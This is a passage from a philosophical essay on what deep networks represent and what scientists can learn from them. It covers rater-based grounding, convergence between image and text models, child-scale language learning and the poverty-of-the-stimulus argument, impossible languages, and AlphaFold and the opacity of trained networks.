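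An example from Williams shows how predicting text can differ from getting the facts right. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news is slow to spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital, although it correctly predicts what most people would write. A rater who hasn't heard the news would also reward that answer.

Suppose the raters are right about 95 questions out of 100. A state that tracks the facts leads to reward 95 times, and one that tracks the raters' beliefs leads to reward 100 times. If training selects for whatever earns the reward most reliably, it selects for tracking the raters' beliefs. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, which involve the world directly. But a language model's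 history of selection is connected to the world through the raters.

The arithmetic proves less than it seems to. A pupil whose teacher is wrong about 5% of the answers also gets the best marks by matching the teacher's beliefs, but we don't conclude that the pupil's thoughts about whales are about the teacher. Part of the reason is that matching the teacher's beliefs earns marks only because those beliefs are supposed to be true. The same holds for raters, because companies instruct them to reward true answers. A teleosemanticist could therefore say that a rater's mistake is a fault in the training.

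But this reply relies on what the companies intend. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems their functions, and that would be enough for many purposes. It is an awkward answer to Harnad, though, because he wanted to know how symbols could have a meaning that didn't depend on people. Unlike a text-only model, the pupil can also go and look at a whale and discover that the teacher was wrong.

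Some training now avoids the problem by using tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The reward depends on what the program does when it runs, regardless of what anyone believes about it. The case is therefore stronger for states that track the behaviour of programs than for states that track capitals or coconuts.

The conference paper doesn't treat its conclusion as a reason to dismiss language models, because it argues that a system can be competent about the world, and can even understand, without having states directed at the world. It disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly about what the models' states represent, and much less about what the models can do.

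### Neighbours in pictures and in words

If text reflects what the world is like, a network trained only on text and one trained only on pictures should have something in common. In 2023 Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models with 14 image models and found that a linear mapping could translate between their activation spaces fairly precisely. The match improved as the models got larger.

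In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the structure of a single reality as they grow. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things, and Huh and colleagues treat pictures and text as two kinds of shadow. One of their reasons, which resembles Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, is that a network has fewer suitable ways to arrange its activations when it has to do many tasks than when it has to do only a few.

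To compare two networks, they gave pictures to one and the matching captions to the other, then checked whether both networks put the same items close together. They listed each item's nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. They compared neighbours because vectors from different networks can't be compared directly, since they may not even have the same length. Here is a small invented example with two neighbours for each item.

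| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the text model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, whale | dog, whale | 1 |
| Dog | cat, whale | cat, whale | 1 |
| Whale | boat, dog | dog, cat | 0.5 |
| Boat | whale, dog | car, bus | 0 |
| Car | bus, boat | bus, boat | 1 |
| Bus | car, boat | car, boat | 1 |

The image model puts the whale next to the boat, perhaps because both appear against blue water. The text model puts the whale with the animals and the boat with the vehicles. The average share is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Two unrelated models would still score 0.4 on average, because each list contains two of only five possible neighbours.

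Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia and measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours a language model and an image model had in common. Chance would give about 0.01. Better language models tended to agree more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that even the best pairs shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

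### What remains after correcting for size

Much of the reported agreement disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance matches, but the correction affected some measures far more than others. Centred kernel alignment is a global measure, which compares the similarities between *all* pairs of items in one network with those in the other. Suppose two networks simply output random numbers. If each has d units and the researchers test n items, the simplest version of this measure gives an expected score of roughly

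d / (d + n).

With 1,000 items, two unrelated random networks score about 0.09 if each has 100 units and 0.80 if each has 4,000. In a large random network, each item is far more similar to itself than to any other item. Both networks share this pattern, which raises their score. Activations in trained networks are much less random, so their scores are inflated less.

Neighbour lists don't have this particular problem, because an item never counts as its own neighbour. In the Wikipedia test, the overlap expected by chance is 0.01 whether the networks have 100 units or 4,000. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction largely removed the growth of centred kernel alignment with model size, while the overlap between neighbours continued to grow. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only in their local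 neighbourhoods.

Two models can agree locally and still differ greatly in their global structure. Both might put cats next to dogs, cars next to buses and roses next to tulips, while one places the animals nearer to the vehicles and the other places them nearer to the flowers. Their lists of single nearest neighbours would match perfectly. Shi and colleagues arrange such standards of agreement in a lattice from weak to strong, with the overlap of neighbours near the bottom and the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis claims at the top. So the evidence that Huh and colleagues relied on largely survived the correction, but it only ever supported a weaker claim than their hypothesis.

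### From shared structure to a shared reality

Even a perfect score on every measure would not complete the argument, because different things can have the same structure. Three towns along a railway, with 10 kilometres between the first two and 20 between the last two, have the same structure as three events separated by 10 years and then 20. Landau and Keren therefore deny that a similar arrangement settles what a network's states are about. The text model's states might be about which words occur together, and the image model's about colours and outlines. The two would still match to the extent that words and outlines both reflect how the world is arranged.

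In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant notes that representation, unlike similarity, has a direction. A map resembles a city as much as the city resembles the map, but the city doesn't represent the map. Similarity also doesn't determine which city a map represents. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, even if some of the streets match. Ruyant thinks norms of use determine what a model represents, and concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers define, and not the world directly.

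Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. In the best-known argument for this kind of realism, Putnam said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of theories that were successful in their day although their central terms referred to nothing. Physicists, for instance, made accurate predictions about light while believing it was a vibration in an invisible ether.

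Some realists answer that the equations for light survived when physicists gave up the ether, so the theories were right about structure. This version of realism is the closest to the Platonic hypothesis, since the measures compare only structure. It also faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Since even grains of sand can be matched with an Othello board, knowing only the structure of some relation among things tells us almost nothing about them except how many there are.

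Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than agreement between scientists. Triangulation, one of Buckner's tests for artefacts, works only to the extent that the methods don't share their mistakes. Image models learn from photographs people took and text-only models learn from text people wrote, and people photograph and write about what interests them. Both kinds of model may therefore treat a whale as important and a particular species of mud worm as negligible. Their agreement could come partly from human interests, which are only a small part of reality.

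Landau and Keren don't think the hypothesis is hopeless. They suggest that its defenders find out which later parts of the network use the matching activations, and for which tasks. In the invented example, researchers could move the image model's state for the whale away from the boat and towards the dog, to match the text model, and test whether the image model gets better or worse at telling whales from boats. An improvement would show that the text model's arrangement was closer to what the task requires. If the model got worse, that would show that the blue water was useful for the task, and that raising the agreement score would have made the model worse at identifying whales.

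## Networks trained on a child's share of data, and what is innate

Huh and colleagues compared models trained on more text and pictures than anyone could take in over many lifetimes. Children learn to talk from far less, and philosophers have long disagreed about how they do it. Nativists hold that much of our learning depends on innate mechanisms or knowledge specific to one domain, such as language or physical objects. Empiricists, including Buckner, hold that it depends mostly on general mechanisms that work in many domains. Neither side now thinks a newborn's mind is completely blank. Training a network on roughly what a child sees and hears is one way to test the empiricist view, because engineers know what they built into the network.

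### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for nativism is Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences could explain this with either of two rules: move the first "is", or move the "is" of the main clause. The first rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the second turns it into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

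The general argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, has four steps in Millière and Buckner's account:

1. The sentences children hear are compatible with many different grammars.
2. The correct grammar isn't simpler or more natural than the others in any way that would lead a general-purpose learner to it.
3. Children reliably acquire the correct grammar anyway, without explicit correction and without making the mistakes that the other grammars would produce.
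4. Children must therefore have innate constraints, specific to language, that guide them to it.

A theorem E. M. Gold proved in 1967 seemed to support this. It shows that for some sets of languages, no method guarantees that a learner who hears only correct sentences will settle on the right language. Suppose one language allows at most one "very" before "good", another allows at most two, and so on, and one more language has no limit. A learner who guesses "no limit" when the limit is seven will never hear a sentence that shows the mistake, but a learner who always guesses the highest number heard so far will never settle on "no limit" when that is correct.

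Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that the theorem is about sets of languages, not about whether any particular language is learnable, and that its assumptions probably don't hold for children. The theorem also leaves out probability. Someone who has heard a million sentences without eight "very"s in a row has some reason to think that people don't say that. Language models can use this kind of evidence because raising the probability of what occurs in the training text lowers the probability of everything else.

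Large language models count against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from data even in principle, but the poverty of the stimulus argument makes a weaker claim, about the data children get. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process syntax much as adults do, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. If a sentence that decides between two grammars turned up once in every million words, a child would have heard it about 50 times and Llama 2 would have processed it more than a million times. The argument's first step could then be true of the child and false of the model.

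### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Learning words raises a similar problem. A child who hears "ball" while looking at a playroom must work out whether the word refers to the ball, its colour, the game or something else. Some psychologists think children rely on built-in assumptions, for example that different words have different meanings. Others think children can get started just by tracking which words and sights occur together.

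Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested the simpler explanation on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life. The researchers gave the network 600,000 still frames from the video and transcripts of 37,500 utterances.

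One part of the network turned each frame into a vector v, and another turned each utterance into a vector u. Training brought the vectors of a frame and the utterance that accompanied it closer together and pushed other pairs apart. For frame i, the loss was

loss = −log [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ)],

where τ is a constant and the sum covers all the utterances in the current batch. The fraction is the softmax function that transformers use for attention. Suppose there are two utterances and τ is 0.07. If a frame's product is 0.5 with its own utterance and 0.4 with the other, the fraction is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If training moves the products to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.01. A second loss did the same for matching each utterance to its frame.

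The network's vision part, a convolutional network, had already been trained on the same child's video without any words or labels, and most of its weights then stayed fixed. A version that learned everything from scratch did nearly as well, with 58.3% accuracy compared with 61.6%.

The researchers tested whether the network, given a word and four frames, could pick the frame that showed what the word named. The test covered 22 common words, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

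| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| Same, with utterances and frames paired at random | 26.7% |
| Same, with an untrained vision part | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web | 66.7% |
| Classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames from this child | 81.6% |

The second row shows that the network depended on words and sights occurring together, and the third shows that it needed to learn about images as well as words. Its mistakes also fit this explanation. For example, the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the network associated the word with sand.

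A network could pick the right frame by associating "crib" with the whole bedroom rather than with the crib itself. The researchers therefore tested 64 words with pictures of single objects on a white background, and accuracy fell to 34.7%. Some of these words had occurred only three times in training, and the pictures looked unlike the child's home, so the drop has several possible causes. But it suggests that much of what the network had learned was tied to the scenes it was trained on.

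In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) used automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video from three children, including the child from the first study, and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 kinds of object. The best networks for the three children reached 51%, 49% and 43% accuracy. The parents of the child whose networks scored lowest often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Training on about three and a half times as much data from the first child raised accuracy on the original 22 words only from 56.9% to 63.2%.

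Vong and colleagues conclude that making real progress on learning words doesn't require special assumptions about word meaning. The evidence supports this modest claim for common nouns. *Objects Before Words* (2026) reports that such assumptions can still help. Its network groups each scene into objects and tracks them over time before matching them with words, which raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on a 15-word version of the test.

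Nativists can reply that innate tendencies may have shaped the data the network learned from, which is a stronger objection than pointing to its remaining errors. The camera recorded what the child turned to look at, and adults talked about what interested him, so any innate tendency to look at faces, moving things or whatever an adult is attending to would have affected what was recorded. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions and attention helped the network. The experiment therefore shows that a general mechanism can learn some words from a child's experience, but not that such a mechanism could have produced that experience.

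### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard collection that includes 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announced the latest round, which keeps these limits and adds a multilingual category.

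Researchers usually test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "The cats near the door sleep" and "The cats near the door sleeps", and count how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. On BLiMP, a test with 67,000 such pairs, people choose correctly about 90% of the time. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of results from several rounds of BabyLM and related studies, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that BabyLM models had also learned a diverse range of constructions (pairings of form and meaning), including hard ones.

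These scores overstate how well a model can do with a child's data. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and a larger language model wrote a third of the text. Models also train on the same text repeatedly. The third round limited them to ten passes, but ten passes over 100 million words is still a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard.

BLiMP also mostly tests common patterns, whereas the nativist argument relies on rare ones, and models do worst on those. On a test built around rare patterns, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Models did little better than chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. In an earlier study, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of speech to children and found that the networks didn't follow the correct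 rule for turning statements like the one about the barking dog into questions.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that it is right. A model might fail because it lacks innate grammar, or because it can't see what people are talking about, take part in a conversation or hear intonation.

Bazin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that models and children must learn differently because models do about equally well whether they train on speech to children or on Wikipedia. But children in some societies hear little speech directed at them, as Bazin and colleagues mention, and still learn to talk. Models and children might therefore both be insensitive to this difference. Bazin and colleagues reply that children at least learn from speech and not from writing, so the proportion of speech should matter.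 But the models train on transcripts, which leave out most of what distinguishes speech from writing.

Other experiments show that a network can learn the right rule even when its training data also fit a wrong one. Millière and Buckner cite work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models only on sentences in which the subject stood next to its verb. Such sentences fit both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". The models still got agreement right in new sentences where other words came between subject and verb. This counts against the second step of the argument, since a learner without built-in grammar favoured the correct rule. However, the models weren't trained on a child's input, and the networks in Yedetore's study did not favour the correct rule for questions.

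### Languages nobody could learn

If innate constraints limit which grammars children can acquire, there should be languages that no child could learn. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argue that language models have no such limits. As Grindrod (2024) presents the argument in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, engineers could train a model on such a language and it would do as well as current models do on English, so the model would not be doing what people do.

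In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether language models can tell possible languages from impossible ones. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words. Another put the marker for a singular verb four words after the verb, as in "Ann walk to the old mill S today". Linguists know of no human language with a grammatical rule that works by counting words. The model had more trouble with the altered versions than with English, and Ladyman and Nefdt cite this result against the claim that language models can't make the distinction.

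The counting rule is the most interesting case, because random shuffling destroys information that any learner would need. But Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had compared it with the wrong alternative. In their normal version the marker came directly after the verb, so the model may have learned it more easily only because the two were adjacent. A better comparison would put the marker as far from the verb as the counting rule does, but at a position that depended on the sentence's phrases.

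Two other studies from 2025 extended the experiment beyond English, with different results. Yang and colleagues used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 Small could largely distinguish real languages from their altered versions, but didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues found that in most cases the model learned the altered version as easily as the original.

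Even if networks clearly learned real languages more easily, part of the disagreement would remain. Chomsky claims that children *cannot* learn certain languages, whereas GPT-2 Small only learns some of them less well. But if a network without innate grammar learns real languages more easily, human languages may share some features because those features suit learners in general, and innate grammar would be needed to explain fewer of them.

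### What the architecture takes for granted

Every network's design favours some solutions before training starts, so none is a blank slate. A convolutional network is designed to detect a feature wherever it appears and to treat nearby pixels as related. The first vision transformers had much less built in. They processed every patch of a picture with the same weights, but had to learn from examples which patches were neighbours.

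Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but overtook them when trained on collections of 14 million to 300 million. An assumption that engineers build into a network can thus substitute for many examples, and nativists say the same of innate assumptions in children. The result also gives empiricists some support, since with enough data the network could do without the built-in assumption.

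Calling such an assumption innate *knowledge* seems too strong. Nothing in an untrained convolutional network represents the claim that position doesn't matter, the way a trained network's state can represent a noun's number. The assumption is the way the network uses its weights. But much the same might be true of the constraints that Chomsky calls Universal Grammar. They are supposed to limit which grammars a child considers, and a brain's wiring could do that without representing any rule of grammar.

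So it is more useful to ask how specific an assumption is. Convolution suits photographs, Go boards and other data in which patterns can shift position, and attention suits both language and pictures. Neither contains anything like a rule about moving the main clause's verb. Both are general mechanisms in the empiricist's sense, although convolution is less general than attention.

Selecting among designs can also build information into a network without training its weights. Some untrained networks resemble the visual cortex because of their architecture alone, and evolution may have shaped the brain's wiring in a similar way. The BabyLM Challenge involves a similar kind of selection, since researchers keep the designs that score well on grammar tests and improve them in the next round. Charpentier and colleagues report that the most successful entries changed the architecture or the training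 method, and that the most popular approach, presenting examples in a special order, worked less well. The challenge's limit of 100 million words doesn't include what researchers learned from earlier attempts, just as a child's 50 million words don't include what evolution may have contributed.

### What a language model is a model of

Some researchers draw much larger conclusions. Steven Piantadosi argues that the success of language models refutes Chomsky's approach to linguistics. Marco Baroni proposes treating an untrained network as a theory of which grammars are possible, and the same network after training as a grammar of one language. The assumptions built into a transformer would then be a hypothesis about what learners bring to language.

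Chomskyans reply that linguistics studies competence, the system in a speaker's mind, while language models learn only from performance, what people say and write. Gabe Dupre argues that the two differ widely. People say things like "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", which cause problems for theories of English syntax, and nobody says the extremely long sentences that their grammar allows. A model that predicts text well must reproduce sentences like those two examples, but it doesn't need to allow for the extremely long ones.

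Grindrod accepts much of this but denies that competence is the only thing linguists should study. A language is also a set of conventions shared by a community, and these conventions show up in how large numbers of people use words. He proposes that language models are models of a public language in this sense. Their enormous amount of training text, which disqualifies them as models of a child, is then an advantage. Chomsky objects that public languages are arbitrary, since some dialects of German are closer to Dutch than to other German dialects. Grindrod answers that economists can study wages in the north of England even though somebody has to decide where the north begins.

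Grindrod stresses, however, that before a model can count as a theory, researchers still have to say which parts of the network correspond to which features of the language, and how accurate the match has to be. Without that, the network only predicts which word comes next, and few linguists want a theory of that.

Ladyman and Nefdt make the broader claim that language models capture some of the "modal structure" of language, meaning the patterns that hold in possible cases as well as actual ones and so support predictions. A scientific model can capture such patterns without describing the mechanism responsible for them. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions without any account of forces, and even Earth-centred models predicted them fairly well. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Kepler's model and the Earth-centred ones. In *How Linguistics Learned to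 Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) regard language models as working proofs that a system can learn language from usage and by degrees, but not as replacements for linguistic theory.

A Chomskyan could accept that language models have modal structure in Ladyman and Nefdt's sense, because the standard is low enough that Earth-centred astronomy meets it. The experiments on impossible languages are more demanding, since they test how a model handles languages that don't exist. If Ziv and colleagues are right, GPT-2 Small can capture which sentences are possible in English but almost nothing about which languages are possible for people. It could still serve as Grindrod's model of a public language, but Baroni would need a different architecture for his theory of possible grammars.

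## AlphaFold and what scientists learn from an opaque network

For decades, biologists wanted simply to predict the shapes of proteins, whereas few linguists want only to predict the next word. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps to explain what the protein does in a cell. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold, a series of networks from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. Nobody can state the rules it uses, and philosophers disagree about what scientists can learn from such a network.

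### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold depends on evidence from evolution. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Suppose the amino acids at positions 3 and 8 touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that flips only one charge makes the two amino acids repel each other, so that mutation is more likely to survive if a second one flips the other charge.

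| Species | Position 3 | Position 8 | Position 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | + | − | + |
| Frog | + | − | − |
| Fly | − | + | + |
| Yeast | − | + | − |

Positions 3 and 8 always have opposite charges, which suggests that they are close together. Position 12 varies independently of both.

The first AlphaFold (2018) mainly used a convolutional network. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, relies on attention. Its input is the protein's sequence, the aligned sequences of its evolutionary relatives and, where available, the known shapes of a few similar proteins. The network works on two tables, one with a row for each relative and a column for each position in the chain, and the other with an entry for every pair of positions. For a chain of 300 amino acids, the table of pairs has 90,000 entries.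 In each of 48 blocks of layers, the network uses the table of relatives to update the table of pairs, and uses the table of pairs to influence how much the entries for different positions in the table of relatives draw on one another.

The pairs have to fit together into a possible object. If position 3 is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from position 8, and position 8 is 4 from position 20, then positions 3 and 20 can't be more than 9 apart. For any three positions i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

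d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k).

Jumper and colleagues didn't program this rule directly. They arranged the updates in triangles, so that the network revises its entry for one pair of amino acids using the entries for the other two pairs in the triangle.

The last part of the network builds the protein's shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, facing the same way, and repeatedly moves and turns each one. Neighbours in the chain can separate during this process, so the network can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again on its own output.

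AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how accurately the network has placed it relative to its surroundings. On 10,795 chains that were newer than the training data, the line that best fitted the results was

accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17.

A chain with a confidence of 90 therefore had an accuracy of about 88.6 on average, though individual chains scattered around the line.

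In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test on protein structures that laboratories had just determined but not yet published. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Beisbart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that AlphaFold 2 has since predicted over 200 million structures, a high fraction of them very accurately, and that AlphaFold 3 handles a broader range of biological complexes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) noted that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

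AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, or when its shape comes mostly from contact with other proteins.

### The shape without the folding

Jumper and colleagues describe their task as only the "structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. AlphaFold doesn't show how a chain folds. The researchers extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network, one for each block in each of four passes, and played in order these look like a film of a protein folding. But the sequence starts with all the amino acids at one point, and the links between them break along the way, neither of which happens when a real chain folds. Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the visual cortex hope that the layers match stages in the brain, but AlphaFold can predict structures without its blocks matching anything in a cell.

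The network can also predict a shape correctly without information about what causes it. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can predict the shape of such a protein even though its input doesn't include the haem, which an explanation of the shape would have to include.

### What a trained network hides

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its results. On this definition, research can reduce opacity. The modular addition network was opaque to Nanda and colleagues when they finished training it, and much less so once they had worked out its circuit.

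Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Suppose a program calculates 7!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7. Someone might know that it multiplies the numbers one after another but not how the code stores the running product. Someone who knows both might still not know that a faulty memory chip changed the result from 5,040 to 5,041 in one run.

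Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that trained networks lack functional and structural transparency. The algorithm that a trained network runs developed during training, so no programmer can state it, and it is unclear how the weights carry it out. Engineers know the training algorithm, and they can achieve a good deal of run transparency by recording every input, weight and activation, but the record is an enormous list of unlabeled numbers.

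Creel thinks scientists are right to want more than this, partly because transparency helps them detect errors. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register 600 million particle collisions per second, and sorting algorithms discard all but about 100. Some physicists have considered using deep networks for the sorting. If a network discarded the interesting collisions for a bad reason, nobody could examine them later. AlphaFold's errors are easier to catch because a laboratory can still determine the protein's structure.

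Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that refusing to trust an AI system without full transparency may hold it to an unusually high standard, since human scientists also generalise from limited evidence and can be wrong. This is a reasonable point about trust, but a scientist can trust a result without understanding why it is true.

### Moles, medical records and faces

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is a smaller obstacle to understanding than it seems. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

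She begins with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters, even though the rule let a coin stay where most of its neighbours were different. This showed that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Researchers had to study how people choose where to live to find out whether such preferences actually do, since knowing more about the model would not have helped.

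Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Because doctors already have extensive evidence about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy and find new visual patterns worth investigating. The training photographs showed mostly white skin, so this understanding is limited to part of the population.

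Another network, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. Researchers have much less evidence about why the patterns it uses are associated with those problems. Deep Patient did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

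Sullivan's last example is a network that compared photographs of two men from dating sites and, 91% of the time, picked the one who described himself as gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they acknowledged that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming, which provides no evidence about hormones. Sullivan concludes that since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must explain the difference.

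The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that her comparison shows only that the link matters. Three plants in equally poor light may grow better or worse depending on how much water they get, but that doesn't make light unimportant.

Räz and Beisbart also reject one of Sullivan's analogies. She points out that someone can learn about the climate from a computer model without knowing how the computer calculates factorials. They answer that such a person at least knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody can write down the function that correctly sorts pictures of handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and a standard collection has correct labels for only 70,000 pictures.

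Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that a network can be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose doctors usually place a ruler next to a mole that worries them before they photograph it. A network could learn to detect rulers and do very well on photographs from the same clinics. The evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer would be just as strong, but the network wouldn't be using it. Researchers have to learn something about the network to find out whether it uses that evidence, so Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty can't be cleanly separated from ignorance of the model.

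Sullivan thinks saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer, provide enough of this knowledge. A map might well show that the network relies on the ruler. Räz and Beisbart object that each map describes the network's behaviour only for one picture and slight variations of it, and that some popular methods fail basic tests of whether their maps depend on what the network has learned.

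Researchers could also crop the rulers out of the photographs and see whether accuracy fell. That would show which features the network depends on, but not how it combines them. Räz and Beisbart therefore seem right that understanding a phenomenon with a network requires some knowledge of the network, but it may require far less than knowing the network's algorithm.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart argues that to understand why something is the case, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, be justified in accepting it, and be able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened if things had been slightly different. A network that predicts well might contain such an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept it or reason with it.

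Beisbart excludes networks whose architecture engineers have adapted to a specific problem, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. This exception doesn't help much here, because the triangle updates reflect a fact of geometry that holds for any object and doesn't explain why one protein chain coils into a spiral and another forms a sheet. In the 2026 encyclopedia entry, Beisbart nevertheless suggests that one could perhaps say AlphaFold 2 provides an understanding of protein folding, or even has such understanding itself, as a definition like Freeborn's might allow. If "folding" means the process, the suggestion that AlphaFold 2 gives biologists this understanding goes too far.

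### Suggesting a claim and supporting it

Duede thinks philosophers have worried too much about opacity because they have overlooked how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. He thinks opacity matters when a network's output is itself the claim, but not when the output only suggests a claim that scientists then establish by other means.

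His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature, σ. Researchers suspected a connection and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They then measured how strongly each input affected the loss, found that three mattered most, and combined these into a new quantity, the slope. Their first conjecture about it failed on knots they had constructed as difficult cases. A revised version became a theorem: there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the type called hyperbolic,

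|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³,

where vol and inj are two further geometric measures, the volume and the injectivity radius. The theorem thus limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Its proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

Duede's other example is the prediction of earthquake aftershocks. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory ranked them correctly about 58% of the time, and a deep network did so 85% of the time. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, and none was among the network's inputs or outputs. The network gave researchers a reason to revise the theory, but the revised theory needs support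 from physics and from actual aftershocks, because a quantity could match the network's predictions even where they are wrong.

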